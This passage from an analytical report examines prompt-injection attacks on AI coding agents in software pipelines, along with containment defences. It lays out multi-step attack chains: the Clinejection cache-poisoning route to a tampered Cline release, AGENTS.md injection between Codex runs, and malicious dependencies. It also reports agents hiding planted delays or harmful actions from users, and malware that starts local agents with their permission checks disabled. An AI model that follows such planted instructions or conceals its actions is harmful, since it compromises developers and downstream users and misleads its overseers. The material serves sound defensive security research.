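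Leaked system information is also harder to make useless than a leaked credential. The owner of a stolen token can revoke it in minutes. If a device's software version leaks, the owner can install an update, but changing a network's layout or renaming hundreds of machines takes much longer. A network diagram can therefore remain useful to an attacker long after the company has replaced all its keys.

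There is less evidence on leaks of system information than on leaks of credentials. Guan, RyotaK, Microsoft and Meged all tried to obtain keys or tokens, probably in part because success is easy to verify. MITRE lists files and command output among the data that could have left through Hugging Face, but this describes what the flaw allowed, not an observed theft. NetInjectBench doesn't measure how much an attacker could do with a leaked network layout.

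The experiments with credentials apply in part to system information, because a comment or a download count can carry a host name as easily as a key. A model may also be less likely to refuse to reveal system information than a key. Microsoft's researchers expected Claude to refuse to print anything that looked like a key, so they had it alter the key first. An attacker may not need to disguise a firmware version, since reporting firmware versions is a normal part of the agent's work.

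## How one hijacked agent leads to wider compromise

An attacker who steals a key from a runner can use any system that key gives access to. The attacker may also be able to change files that other programs rely on, and so take over systems the agent had no access to.

The blast radius of a component is everything an attacker could reach or damage after taking it over. Attackers enlarge it through lateral movement, which means using one compromised component to get into another with different access, for example by moving from a job that sorts issues to one that publishes releases. Persistence means keeping access or influence after the original way in has closed, for instance after GitHub has destroyed the runner.

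An agent's own permissions can be a poor guide to how far a compromise could spread. In an interview with Help Net Security, Meged advises operators to trace everything the agent can influence to the later steps that use it, and to check whether those steps have more access than the agent.

### What outlasts a temporary runner

When a job ends, GitHub deletes the hosted runner and any program an attacker started on it, but the job may already have changed something that outlasts the runner.

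| What the attacker changes or takes | What uses it next | When the effect ends |
|---|---|---|
| A workspace, the folder that steps in a job share | Later steps in the same job | When the job ends, unless a step passes the files on |
| A cache | Other workflows in the repository | When GitHub or a maintainer deletes the entry |
| An instruction file | Every agent run that loads that copy | When the job ends, or when somebody removes the file if a maintainer has merged it |
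| A publishing credential | The attacker, from any machine | When it expires or the owner revokes it |
| A published package | Everyone who installs that version | When each user has removed it and repaired the damage |

The cache is the easiest of these to overlook. It stores files that a pipeline reuses, such as downloaded packages, so later runs start faster. In GitHub Actions, a workflow can write to the cache even if its workflow file never mentions caching. A workflow that starts when somebody opens an issue runs on the repository's default branch, so it shares a cache with the release workflows that run there. Making the job's token read-only doesn't stop the job from writing to that cache.

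### Clinejection

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that used Claude to sort new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow, and Claude could run shell commands in it. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan explains how an attacker could have used this workflow to publish software under Cline's name.

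1. The attacker opens an issue whose title imitates an error message and tells the agent to install a helper package. The workflow copies the title into the prompt.
2. The agent installs the package, which appears to belong to Cline's repository but comes from the attacker's fork. The installation runs the attacker's script, and the model has no chance to inspect it first.
3. The script now controls the runner. It can steal the key for Anthropic's model, the only valuable secret in the job, but the job's token can't change Cline's code.
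4. The script fills the shared cache until GitHub deletes the older entries, and then stores altered copies of the packages that Cline's nightly release uses.
5. At about two in the morning, UTC, the nightly release starts on a new runner and loads the altered packages. The attacker's code now runs in a job that holds three publishing tokens. One is for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and the others are for two marketplaces that distribute Cline's editor extension.
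6. The attacker uses a token to publish a tampered version, which users then install as an ordinary update.

The altered cache entry gives the attacker persistence because it outlasts the first runner, and lateral movement when the release job loads it. Since November 2025, GitHub has deleted excess cache entries immediately instead of once a day, so the fourth step now takes minutes.

Cline's production releases didn't use the cache, but the tokens for its nightly releases could also publish the production version. The extension marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, not to a single extension, and on npm both versions belonged to the same package. Cline told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but that rule applied to Cline's own workflow, and somebody with a token could publish without running it.

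Khan reproduced the beginning of the chain in a demonstration on a copy of the repository, using Claude Opus 4.5. The agent installed the package in every attempt, though Khan doesn't give the number of attempts.

### The tampered Cline package

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline, which responded only after Khan published the details on 9 February. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the maintainers' statement, says that Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. It replaced the marketplace tokens but deleted the wrong npm token, leaving the exposed one active.

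The next day, an anonymous person told Khan by email that they had working credentials for Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked every old token. On 17 February, somebody used an npm token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

The attacker had added one line that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and left the rest of the program identical to the previous release. The version was available for about eight hours, during which the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

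The attack had real victims but did little damage. A researcher at Endor Labs quoted by The Hacker News (2026) rated the impact as low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and installing it didn't start its background service. The attacker could have used the same access to run a program that steals credentials. Rizwan found no unauthorised version of Cline's editor extension, which has many more users.

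The evidence that the attacker got the token by hijacking the issue agent is circumstantial. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly releases failed in an unusual way. Khan recognised the failures as a sign of a cache-attack tool that Khan had written and published. They came before Khan's public disclosure, so somebody else had probably found a way into the cache independently. Aikido had described the same kind of workflow flaw in December.

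Khan says it is unclear whether the attacker got into that cache through the issue agent, though that is the obvious route. Rizwan explains how the flaw worked but does not identify an issue that carried the attack. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" used prompt injection. The evidence that a hijacked agent leaked the publishing token is therefore weaker than the evidence that the leaked token led to a tampered package, which is firm.

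Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell in a pipeline that reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". This overstates how reliably current models follow planted instructions, but it is a sensible assumption for estimating how far a compromise could spread. Under that assumption, Cline's maintainers would have had to consider everything a program on the runner could change, including the cache. They have since removed caches from every workflow that handles publishing credentials and replaced the long-lived npm token with proof of identity that GitHub issues for each run.

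### One Codex run instructs the next

An attacker can also pass instructions from one agent to another within a single job. Meged, the Novee researcher, found this flaw in the workflow OpenAI used to detect duplicate issues in its Codex repository.

The workflow ran Codex twice. The first run, which OpenAI intended to have no tools, read the stranger's issue and classified it. An ordinary program then checked that the answer had an allowed form. The second run used a GitHub token to apply the label. The design is careful because the agent that reads the stranger's text has no token, and the program passes on only a short answer.

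However, both runs used the same workspace, and the first run could still write to it. An attacker's issue could make the first run create an AGENTS.md file. The checking program examined only the classification, which passed. When the second run started, the harness loaded the file as the project's own instructions, so an agent with a token followed the attacker's text.

This is config-file injection, but the attacker doesn't need to submit a file because the first agent writes it. Codex's sandbox protected some sensitive paths, such as the folder for scripts that Git runs automatically, but not AGENTS.md, which can be just as powerful in a workflow that runs an agent.

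OpenAI split the work into two jobs with separate copies of the repository, made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to the protected files. Separating the jobs is the more general fix because it also discards any other file the first agent might leave behind. The flaw was disclosed and has no known victims. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* reports that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation of Novee's findings when Novee presented them in August 2026.

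Novee's attack on Google's agent could have done wider damage. According to Meged, a stranger could gain permission to change the Gemini CLI repository's code by opening one issue. Many people install software built from that repository, so a malicious change could have reached them as an update. Google's advisory gives the flaw a severity score of 10 out of 10. This flaw was also disclosed, and Google fixed it by redesigning how the tool decides what to trust.

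### A dependency that plants an instruction file

In these cases the attacker hijacks an agent and then uses it to compromise a software package. An attack can also start with a package. Most programs use dependencies, which are packages written by other people, and a malicious dependency can take control of an agent working on the program.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes such a demonstration. The company's researchers wrote a malicious library for the Go programming language and used it in a small program that prints a greeting. The library wrote an AGENTS.md file if it found an environment variable specific to Codex. Otherwise it behaved normally, so a developer testing it by hand would have noticed nothing.

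The researchers asked Codex to change the greeting. The build ran the library, which wrote the file, and Codex followed the instructions in that file. It added a five-minute delay at the start of the program and left this out of its description of the change. It also used a code comment to ask AI summarisers not to mention the delay, and the pull request summary didn't mention it. The agent had no internet access during the test, but the pull request carried the altered code out of the sandbox.

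NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI in July 2025. In August, OpenAI concluded that the attack adds little to the risk a compromised dependency already poses, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, since a malicious library can already run code wherever the program runs. In the demonstration, the library could have delayed the program by itself.

But the agent lets the attacker change the project's own source code, which the library cannot do. If a maintainer merges the change, the delay remains even after someone discovers and removes the library. An attacker could plant a subtler flaw the same way and keep it in the project for much longer. OpenAI's answer is right about the immediate damage but doesn't address how long the damage can last.

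The demonstration is weaker evidence that such a change would get past a reviewer. The delay and the comment about AI summarisers were visible in the changed code. The planted file also told Codex to ignore the developer's request, and the resulting program still printed the old greeting. A developer who ran it would have waited five minutes and then seen that the agent hadn't done the job. A maintainer who reads only the summary could still miss the change.

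### Plugin4Shell

Developers also install plugins, which add tools or instructions to a coding agent. A plugin's author can change it after users trust it, so marketplaces pin each plugin to a reviewed version. They record that version's commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of the code, and the agent is supposed to install only that snapshot.

In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that four widely used agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested the pinned version of a plugin without checking which version they received. In the first three, the cause was an ambiguity in Git, the version-control program that fetches the code. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could give a branch the same name as the pinned hash, and Git could then fetch that branch's code instead. The agent still reported a normal installation. Gemini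 CLI had a different error with the same effect.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single line of code. The agent has to check which version is on the disk and stop if it doesn't match the pinned version. A marketplace can't do this for the agent because the substitution happens on the user's machine.

AIR calls the attack zero-click because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace pins a newer version of an installed plugin, the agent downloads it without asking the user and gets the attacker's code instead. The plugin then has the same access as the developer who runs the agent. It can run its own program without needing to manipulate the model, so the attack is closer to ordinary malware than to prompt injection.

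The attacker has to control the plugin's repository, either by writing a useful plugin and later making it malicious, or by taking over someone else's repository. AIR's earlier work suggests that neither is rare. Its researchers published a malicious skill (a package of instructions for agents) as a test, and it spread to more than 26,000 agents. AIR also reported that 925 skills already in use had been hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents.

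The version of the flaw in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot also depends on where the repository is hosted. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that GitHub doesn't allow branch names that look like commit hashes, but Bitbucket and privately run Git servers do. AIR refers to millions of vulnerable agents, but the number at risk depends on how many use plugins hosted outside GitHub, which AIR doesn't give.

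AIR demonstrated the disclosed Plugin4Shell flaw with working attacks against all four products. AIR, which sells its own plugin marketplace and filter, says the whole chain is "proven end to end". But its evidence comes from separate studies of repository takeovers and the pinning flaw, and doesn't include a real attack that combined them.

Anthropic fixed the problem in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Google had retired Gemini CLI and didn't plan a fix, so it told users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity. Copilot had no fix when AIR published. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub said its site blocks the misleading names, and that the researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. GitHub's block covers plugins on its own site, but Copilot still needs the missing check for plugins from elsewhere.

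### Malware that uses the victim's own agents

Malicious packages have also used AI agents that were already on the victim's machine. In August 2025, attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a popular build tool, on npm. They had obtained a publishing token by exploiting a flaw in one of the project's GitHub workflows, which ran text from a pull request's title as a command. The issue title in Clinejection played a similar role, but that attack required an AI model to follow the injected text.

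When a developer installed one of these versions, a script collected credentials from the machine. It also looked for command-line agents, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q, and started them with their permission checks turned off. The script prompted them to search the disk for files likely to contain secrets, such as keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It then uploaded what it had found to public repositories it created in the victims' own GitHub accounts.

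OpenAI's argument about compromised dependencies applies here too, because the script could already read whatever the developer could read. With an agent, the attackers did not have to write code to search for every kind of secret in every place it might be. The agent may also have made the search harder to notice, since developers expect a coding agent to open many files. But the attackers had less control over the result, because a model can refuse the request or search badly.

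The technique appeared again in February 2026, in attacks by the hackerbot-claw account. The account had stolen a token from Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source vulnerability scanner, through a misconfigured pipeline. According to Pillar Security, the attacker used the token to change the project's main branch, make the repository private and delete 97 releases. The attacker also published a malicious version of the project's editor extension, with code meant to make local AI agents collect sensitive information and send it out. All of this took less than 45 minutes.

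Aqua was a victim of this attack, though the extension's code doesn't show how many users lost data. An extension that steals credentials can also lead to further compromises, because some of the developers who install it have tokens for publishing their own packages.

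## Whether models can learn to refuse injected instructions

Many of the attacks on agents would have failed if the model had ignored the attacker's text. AI companies train their models to do that, and the best models of late 2026 follow planted instructions far less often than those of a year earlier. An operator might therefore hope to give an agent valuable credentials, let it read anything and rely on the model to refuse. The alternative is containment, which limits what the agent can reach and do regardless of how the model responds.

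The argument for containment runs as follows:

1. The operator's instructions and the outside text that an agent reads reach the model in one stream.
2. No training so far has stopped models from ever following instructions in the outside text.
3. Attackers can revise an attack that fails and try again.
4. Therefore, the security of a system must not rest on the model's refusal alone.

### Instructions and data in one stream

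The harness puts the operator's instructions and the outside data into one text. It usually labels the parts, and developers train models to give the operator's part priority, but the model processes the labels as input, like the rest of the text.

A model that receives instructions and data in the same stream won't necessarily confuse them, though. People read orders and quotations in the same language and rarely mix them up, and a well-trained model might do as well. But nothing guarantees that a model will keep instructions and data apart, and experiments have to measure how often it fails.

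Training a model to respect the labels also helps only if the labels are correct. The config-file attacks that Isbarov and colleagues tested worked because the harness presented a stranger's file as the operator's instructions.

Spotlighting is meant to make the boundary between instructions and data clearer. The harness marks untrusted text, for example by enclosing it in special delimiters or inserting a character between the words, and the model is instructed to treat marked text as data. Microsoft uses spotlighting in the official MCP server for Azure DevOps, its service for hosting code and running pipelines. The server lets a coding agent read pull requests, pipelines and wikis with the developer's permissions.

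*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes an attack by someone with access to a single project. The attacker hides instructions in an HTML comment in a pull request's description, where a human reviewer doesn't see them. When a developer asks an agent to review the pull request, the agent opens a pipeline in another project, retrieves confidential wiki content there and posts it in the attacker's pull request.

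Microsoft had applied spotlighting to the tools that return pipeline and wiki content, but not to the tool that returns pull request descriptions. The attacker's instructions, which were in a pull request description, therefore reached the agent unmarked, even though the confidential pages it leaked were marked. Microsoft has acknowledged the problem.

Marking the description as well would have made the attack harder, but the researchers who found the flaw say that spotlighting doesn't eliminate the risk. The model still has to follow the marks. The marks also give little protection when the agent needs the marked text as evidence. For example, an agent looking for the cause of a fault can't simply ignore an untrusted log entry from a stranger.

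### The public competition

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies to see how often people could hijack current models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model.

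The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. A participant's attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and hid it from the user in its visible answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates understate how often agents took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in about 16% of attempts, but concealed it well enough to count toward these rates in only about half of those. More resistant models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took it in 1% to 3% of attempts. These higher figures are more relevant for a pipeline agent that nobody watches, because an attacker can use a stolen key whether or not the agent's final answer reveals the theft.

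Many tasks can be vulnerable even when few attempts succeed. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, yet participants eventually hijacked it in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results.

The conditions favoured the attackers in some respects. They could see the whole conversation and the exact action they had to make the model take, and Gray Swan had asked vendors to turn off any filters around their models. Gray Swan also disabled the models' step-by-step reasoning by default, which may have made some of them easier to hijack. In a later test, the attacks worked on 35% of attempts against Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% with it.

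Attacks succeeded least often against coding agents, at 2.5%, compared with 4.8% against agents using other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from records of real coding sessions, looked more like the material in the models' safety training. If so, an agent that manages servers through unusual tools may be easier to hijack than one that edits code, even if both run on the same model.

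The results give little support to the idea that greater capability alone will make models safe. Across the 13 models, scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with resistance to attack, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. The developer's training seems to matter more. Even training a model specifically to resist injected instructions did not guarantee safety. SecAlign 70B was trained this way, and it belonged to a group of openly downloadable models that participants generally found easier to hijack.

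### How much newer models have improved

The competition's models are now old, and the best objection to the argument for containment is that their successors have improved so much. Developers publish test results for new models in reports called system cards. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a comparison from the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. The comparison gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds the figure for Fable 5.

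| Model | Chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The success rate for a single attack attempt fell from 0.5% for Opus 4.8 to 0.2% for Opus 5. The Decoder also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. For coding tasks, with 200 attempts at each scenario, Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the external benchmark.

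Google's models have improved too. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst result in the competition, but *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks carried over from the arena succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models.

OpenAI has made the strongest case that training will keep reducing the problem. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI attacker that improved by competing against models that were learning to resist it. OpenAI then used this attacker to train GPT-5.6. Its researchers hope that safety will keep pace with more capable attackers, because each generation of attacker can help train the next generation of models.

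Yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly more resistant than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Training against one attacker may have taught the model to resist that attacker's methods without helping much against others. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on attacks that unfold over several turns. Operations agents mainly face attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests found higher failure rates for these attacks than for injections sent directly in chat, where failure rates were low.

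Comparing results from different system cards is risky. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta differ in how they test for injection and what they disclose. A model's score also depends on which attacks are used. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts in the competition, 2.5% when Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model, and 4.7% on another Gray Swan benchmark that used especially strong attacks.

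A model's resistance also depends on the kind of attack. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of models that produce compliance documents, found that Claude Sonnet 5 never followed planted text that tried to override its instructions, and leaked data in 2% of tests. The average success rate across all kinds of attack was 10.7%, so some other kinds must have worked much more often. In the September system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. This finding concerns people misusing the model, but false approvals are also common in planted text.

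Many agents also don't run on the most resistant models. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average across the models it covered. No model openly refused in more than 1% of runs. When an attack failed, the agent usually just didn't follow the injected instructions, which protects the system but doesn't warn the operator of the attack.

### Attackers who adapt

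The improvement in these scores is real, but a model that resists known attacks can still be vulnerable to new ones. CAISI demonstrated this in January 2025 with an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best standard attack hijacked the model in 11% of cases. CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for it, and the best of these succeeded in 81% of cases, on tasks the team hadn't used during development. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings.

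That model is long out of date. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much stronger version of the test on models from 2026. They wrote 100 scenarios in which the agent does an ordinary task and reads a tool result that the attacker can edit. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to record a particular blood pressure and heart rate in a health tracker. The attack counts as a success only if the agent calls the tool the attacker intended, with almost exactly the intended values.

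The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams, each starting with a different strategy. The agents tested their attacks on the target and received a score for each. They could see the best attempts so far and shared notes on what had worked. They could make up to 320 attempts on each scenario.

When Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker, its attacks succeeded against every model in some of the 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon was also the most resistant target, but attacks on it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 by the end. Attacks succeeded in 90 scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash and in 99 against each of three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

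The result depended heavily on the attacker. Weaker attacker models succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in at most about 3% of scenarios within 150 attempts. A developer who tested only with those attackers would have concluded that the model was almost immune. The attackers in such tests get stronger as models improve, and criminals can use the new models too.

These results don't mean that attackers could steal credentials in a third of real cases. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to test whether a model follows the wrong person's instructions, not whether it recognises danger. They also turned off Google's protections outside the model. In a smaller test with harmful goals and those protections on, attacks on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in only 6 of 80 scenarios, compared with 99 of 100 in the main test. But the smaller test also used a weaker attacker and allowed only 25 attempts,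 so it doesn't show how much the protections contributed.

Harmless goals are also more realistic for operations agents than they may seem, because an attacker can do damage with requests these agents routinely carry out.

One objection is that real attackers rarely have such good conditions. On a public repository, each attempt leaves a visible issue or pull request, and a maintainer can block the attacker's account. Most of the real attempts that Nakibly and Babo found were so crude that four of their five test models resisted every one.

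An attacker can practise away from the target, because a public workflow file reveals enough to build a private copy and refine the injected text there until it works. The attacker can also practise on a different model, if that model is resistant enough. Dziemian and colleagues found that the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had beaten the weak Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

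One style of attack told the model that it was in a simulated environment with a special control panel. With small changes of wording, it succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Developers can now train against this style. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026, as well as a three-week contest with prizes for hijacking complete agent products. These rounds give developers new attacks to train on, but only the ones that people submit.

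### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, 100 attempts would have an 18% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 attempts would have an 86% chance.

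Measured success rates are often lower than the formula predicts, because real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeed 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. In CAISI's 2025 tests, making 25 attempts at each of five tasks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, while the formula predicts almost 100%. Some tasks are probably easy for the attacker and others nearly impossible, so repeating an attack on the hard ones adds little.

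A low average success rate is only partly reassuring, because some projects may be much more vulnerable than others. An average of 1% could mean that an attack has a 1% chance of working in every project, or that it always works in one project out of 100 and never in the rest. In the second case, a hundred attempts on a typical project would all fail, but an attacker who tries all 100 projects will find the vulnerable one.

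Attackers succeed more often when they learn from their failures. In Kurakin and colleagues' main test, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and 320 attempts in 66%. The second figure would have been about 74% if later attempts had been no better than earlier ones, so the attackers seem to have become more effective as they went on. They improved further when they could reuse what had worked in earlier scenarios, which reduced the share of scenarios in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 150 attempts from 35% to 5%.

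A test with no successful attacks also needs many runs to show that the success rate is low. After *n* runs without a success, a standard statistical method (the 95% Wilson interval) allows a true success rate of up to 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84). The limit is 43% for five runs, as in the GitInject tests, and 2.9% for the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5. Lowering it to 1% would take about 380 runs without a success. These limits assume that the tested attacks are a random sample of the ones the agent will meet, but attackers don't choose their methods at random.

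### When refusal is enough

Refusal will sometimes fail, but that is a reason not to rely on it only if a failure would do serious harm, since people accept small risks from every other kind of software. If an agent can only label issues and can't access any secrets, a successful attack produces a wrong label, and a model that usually refuses injected instructions may be enough protection. If the agent can publish a package, however, a single successful attack could affect everyone who installs the next version.

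Containment can fail too. The Comment and Control attack got past the filter, scanner and firewall that GitHub had put around its Copilot agent. But if a developer puts a secret out of the agent's reach, no wording of an attack can extract it, whereas further training only makes each wording less likely to work.

Training and containment also work well together. If attackers get past the model 2% of the time and past the containment 10% of the time, they get past both only 0.2% of the time if the failures are independent. They may not be, because an attacker who has read the workflow file can plan for both at once. Even so, the competition paper and the Google DeepMind paper both recommend defences outside the model in addition to better training.

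Containment helps less when the attacker wants the agent to reach a false conclusion, because an agent can do that without secrets or network access. The model's own judgment matters more in these cases, but the competition and the Google DeepMind tests counted agents' actions, so their success rates don't show how often a persuasive false explanation would change a review or a diagnosis.

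## Isolating the agent from secrets, the host and the network

Isolation keeps some things out of an agent's reach whatever the model does. The test of an isolation measure is what it still guarantees when an attacker chooses every command the agent runs and every tool call it makes. A rule that works only if the model follows it guarantees nothing in that situation.

GitHub designed its Agentic Workflows on the assumption that an attacker could take over the agent's container and make it do anything its privileges allow, as its *Security Architecture* describes. The security guarantees still depend on other parts working, including the runner's hardware, its operating system and the software that sets up the containers. GitHub also excludes side channels, which are leaks through indirect signs such as timing.

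A sandbox limits a program while it runs, so it applies even if a command does something its text didn't reveal, as Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code. With the command approvals that Meged got around in Claude Code Action, the harness instead examines a command's text before it runs. A sandbox around Git would also have limited the program that Git started in Meged's first attack.

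### Credentials the agent can use but not copy

An operator can start by limiting each job's access, a principle called least privilege. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires every job that writes to GitHub to request only the permissions it needs, so a job that creates issues can't also change pull requests. Narrow permissions also limit what an attacker can do with a stolen token. The attacker can still do everything the token allows until it expires, so a short lifetime limits the damage further.

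Operators can also avoid storing a long-lived key by using workload identity federation, in which a job presents a signed statement of its identity and receives a temporary credential. GitHub supports this for Anthropic's and Google's models. RyotaK's findings showed that the exchange has to happen where the agent can't copy the values used in it.

An agent should also have its own account. If it uses a developer's logins, it can do whatever the developer can, and the logs record its actions under the developer's name. With a separate account, the operator can grant the agent fewer rights and revoke them without locking anyone out. In practice, the two identities are easily mixed. For example, a GitHub Agentic Workflow needs a personal access token to read other repositories, and this token acts on behalf of the person who created it. That person can, however, restrict the token to chosen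 repositories.

A separate account doesn't solve the confused deputy problem, since a stranger's text can still make the agent use its own authority.

A credential proxy gives stronger protection. This is a program that holds a key and adds it to the agent's outgoing requests. Claude Code can do this for commands in its sandbox. The command receives a placeholder instead of the key, and when it sends a request to an approved host, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key. The command can then use the service, but neither the command nor its log contains the key.

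This feature needs careful configuration. Claude Code hides no credentials by default, so the operator has to list each one. If the operator doesn't specify which hosts may receive a key, the proxy will supply it to any approved host. If the key is part of a larger file, the operator provides a search pattern to locate it, and if the pattern matches nothing, the whole file stays readable by default. The proxy also has to decrypt the command's web traffic, and Anthropic still classes this decryption as experimental.

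Some requests also stop working. Amazon's cloud requires a signature that a program computes from the request and its key, so the proxy has to sign each request again with the real key. It can't do this for some kinds of request, such as streaming uploads.

A proxy stops an attacker from copying a key but not from using it through the agent. GitHub warns that its model proxy doesn't distinguish the agent from other code in the agent's container. Malicious code there could therefore send its own requests to the model at the operator's expense. GitHub now stops each run at 1,000 credits ($10) by default, which should limit the cost. The same weakness is more serious if the proxy holds a key for a production database, because the attacker could read or change the data without seeing the key.

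### Containers, files and temporary machines

A container gives a program its own view of the files and network, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. An attacker who finds a flaw in the kernel may be able to break out of the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who has taken over that kernel must also find a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, to reach the host. GitHub's hosted runners are virtual machines, and Agentic Workflows places the agent in a container on the runner. GitHub now also offers microVMs (small virtual machines) as stronger isolation for the agent itself.

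One badly chosen exception can undo this protection. Docker, a widely used container system, accepts commands through a local connection called a socket. Anthropic warns that a program with access to this socket effectively has access to the whole host.

Containers also don't protect secrets that are already inside them. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex runs in a development container without its own sandbox, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including the credentials for Codex. Anthropic notes that isolation doesn't stop an agent from changing the code in a project folder it can write to.

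Coding agents expect the compilers and other tools on the host, so a bare container is often too restrictive for development work. GitHub therefore has a mode that makes some of the host's system folders readable in the agent's container. In this mode, the agent can also read and write the runner's home folder, where cloud login tools often save credentials. *Under the hood*, GitHub's March 2026 description of the design, says that GitHub hides selected paths by covering them with empty folders. If a job logs in to a cloud service before the agent starts, the operator should still check that the agent can't read the saved login.

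Making files read-only prevents changes but not theft. It is most useful for the files that control the harness. If an agent could edit them, it could give its next run more permissions or make the harness start a program outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox prevents commands from changing its settings, its list of MCP servers and the scripts that Git runs automatically. Anthropic's description of the protected files doesn't mention a project's CLAUDE.md, which can influence the next run just as strongly.

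Disposable environments, such as GitHub's hosted runners, limit an attacker's persistence, but they don't protect secrets during the job. A cache can also outlast them, as in Clinejection. GitHub advises operators not to share a writable cache between runs that handle strangers' code and runs on protected branches. Its specification also divides the memory that agents keep between runs by level of trust, so that an agent working on strangers' text can't write to memory that a more trusted agent reads.

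### Limits on outgoing connections

Egress control limits which destinations a program can contact. A command in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy on the same machine, which checks the requested host name against a list of allowed domains.

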